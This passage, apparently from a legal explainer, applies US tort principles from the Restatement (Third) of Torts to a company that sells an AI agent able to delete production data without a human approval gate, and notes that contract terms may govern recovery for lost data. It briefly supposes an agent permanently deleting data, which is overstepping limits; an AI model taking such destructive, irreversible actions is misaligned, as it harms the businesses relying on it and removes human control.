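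Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, the question is whether the defendant's conduct as a whole created a risk. A driver who fails to brake differs from a bystander who fails to help because the driver created the danger by driving. A company that sells a product without a needed warning is like the driver. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an agent able to delete production data would struggle to argue that leaving out an approval gate was merely a failure to help.

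That principle applies most clearly to physical injury and damage to property. US courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they may not treat lost data as damaged property. The software company in the example might therefore have to rely on its contracts. If a contract promised human approval for permanent deletions, the company could base a claim on that promise, although another clause might cap what it could recover.
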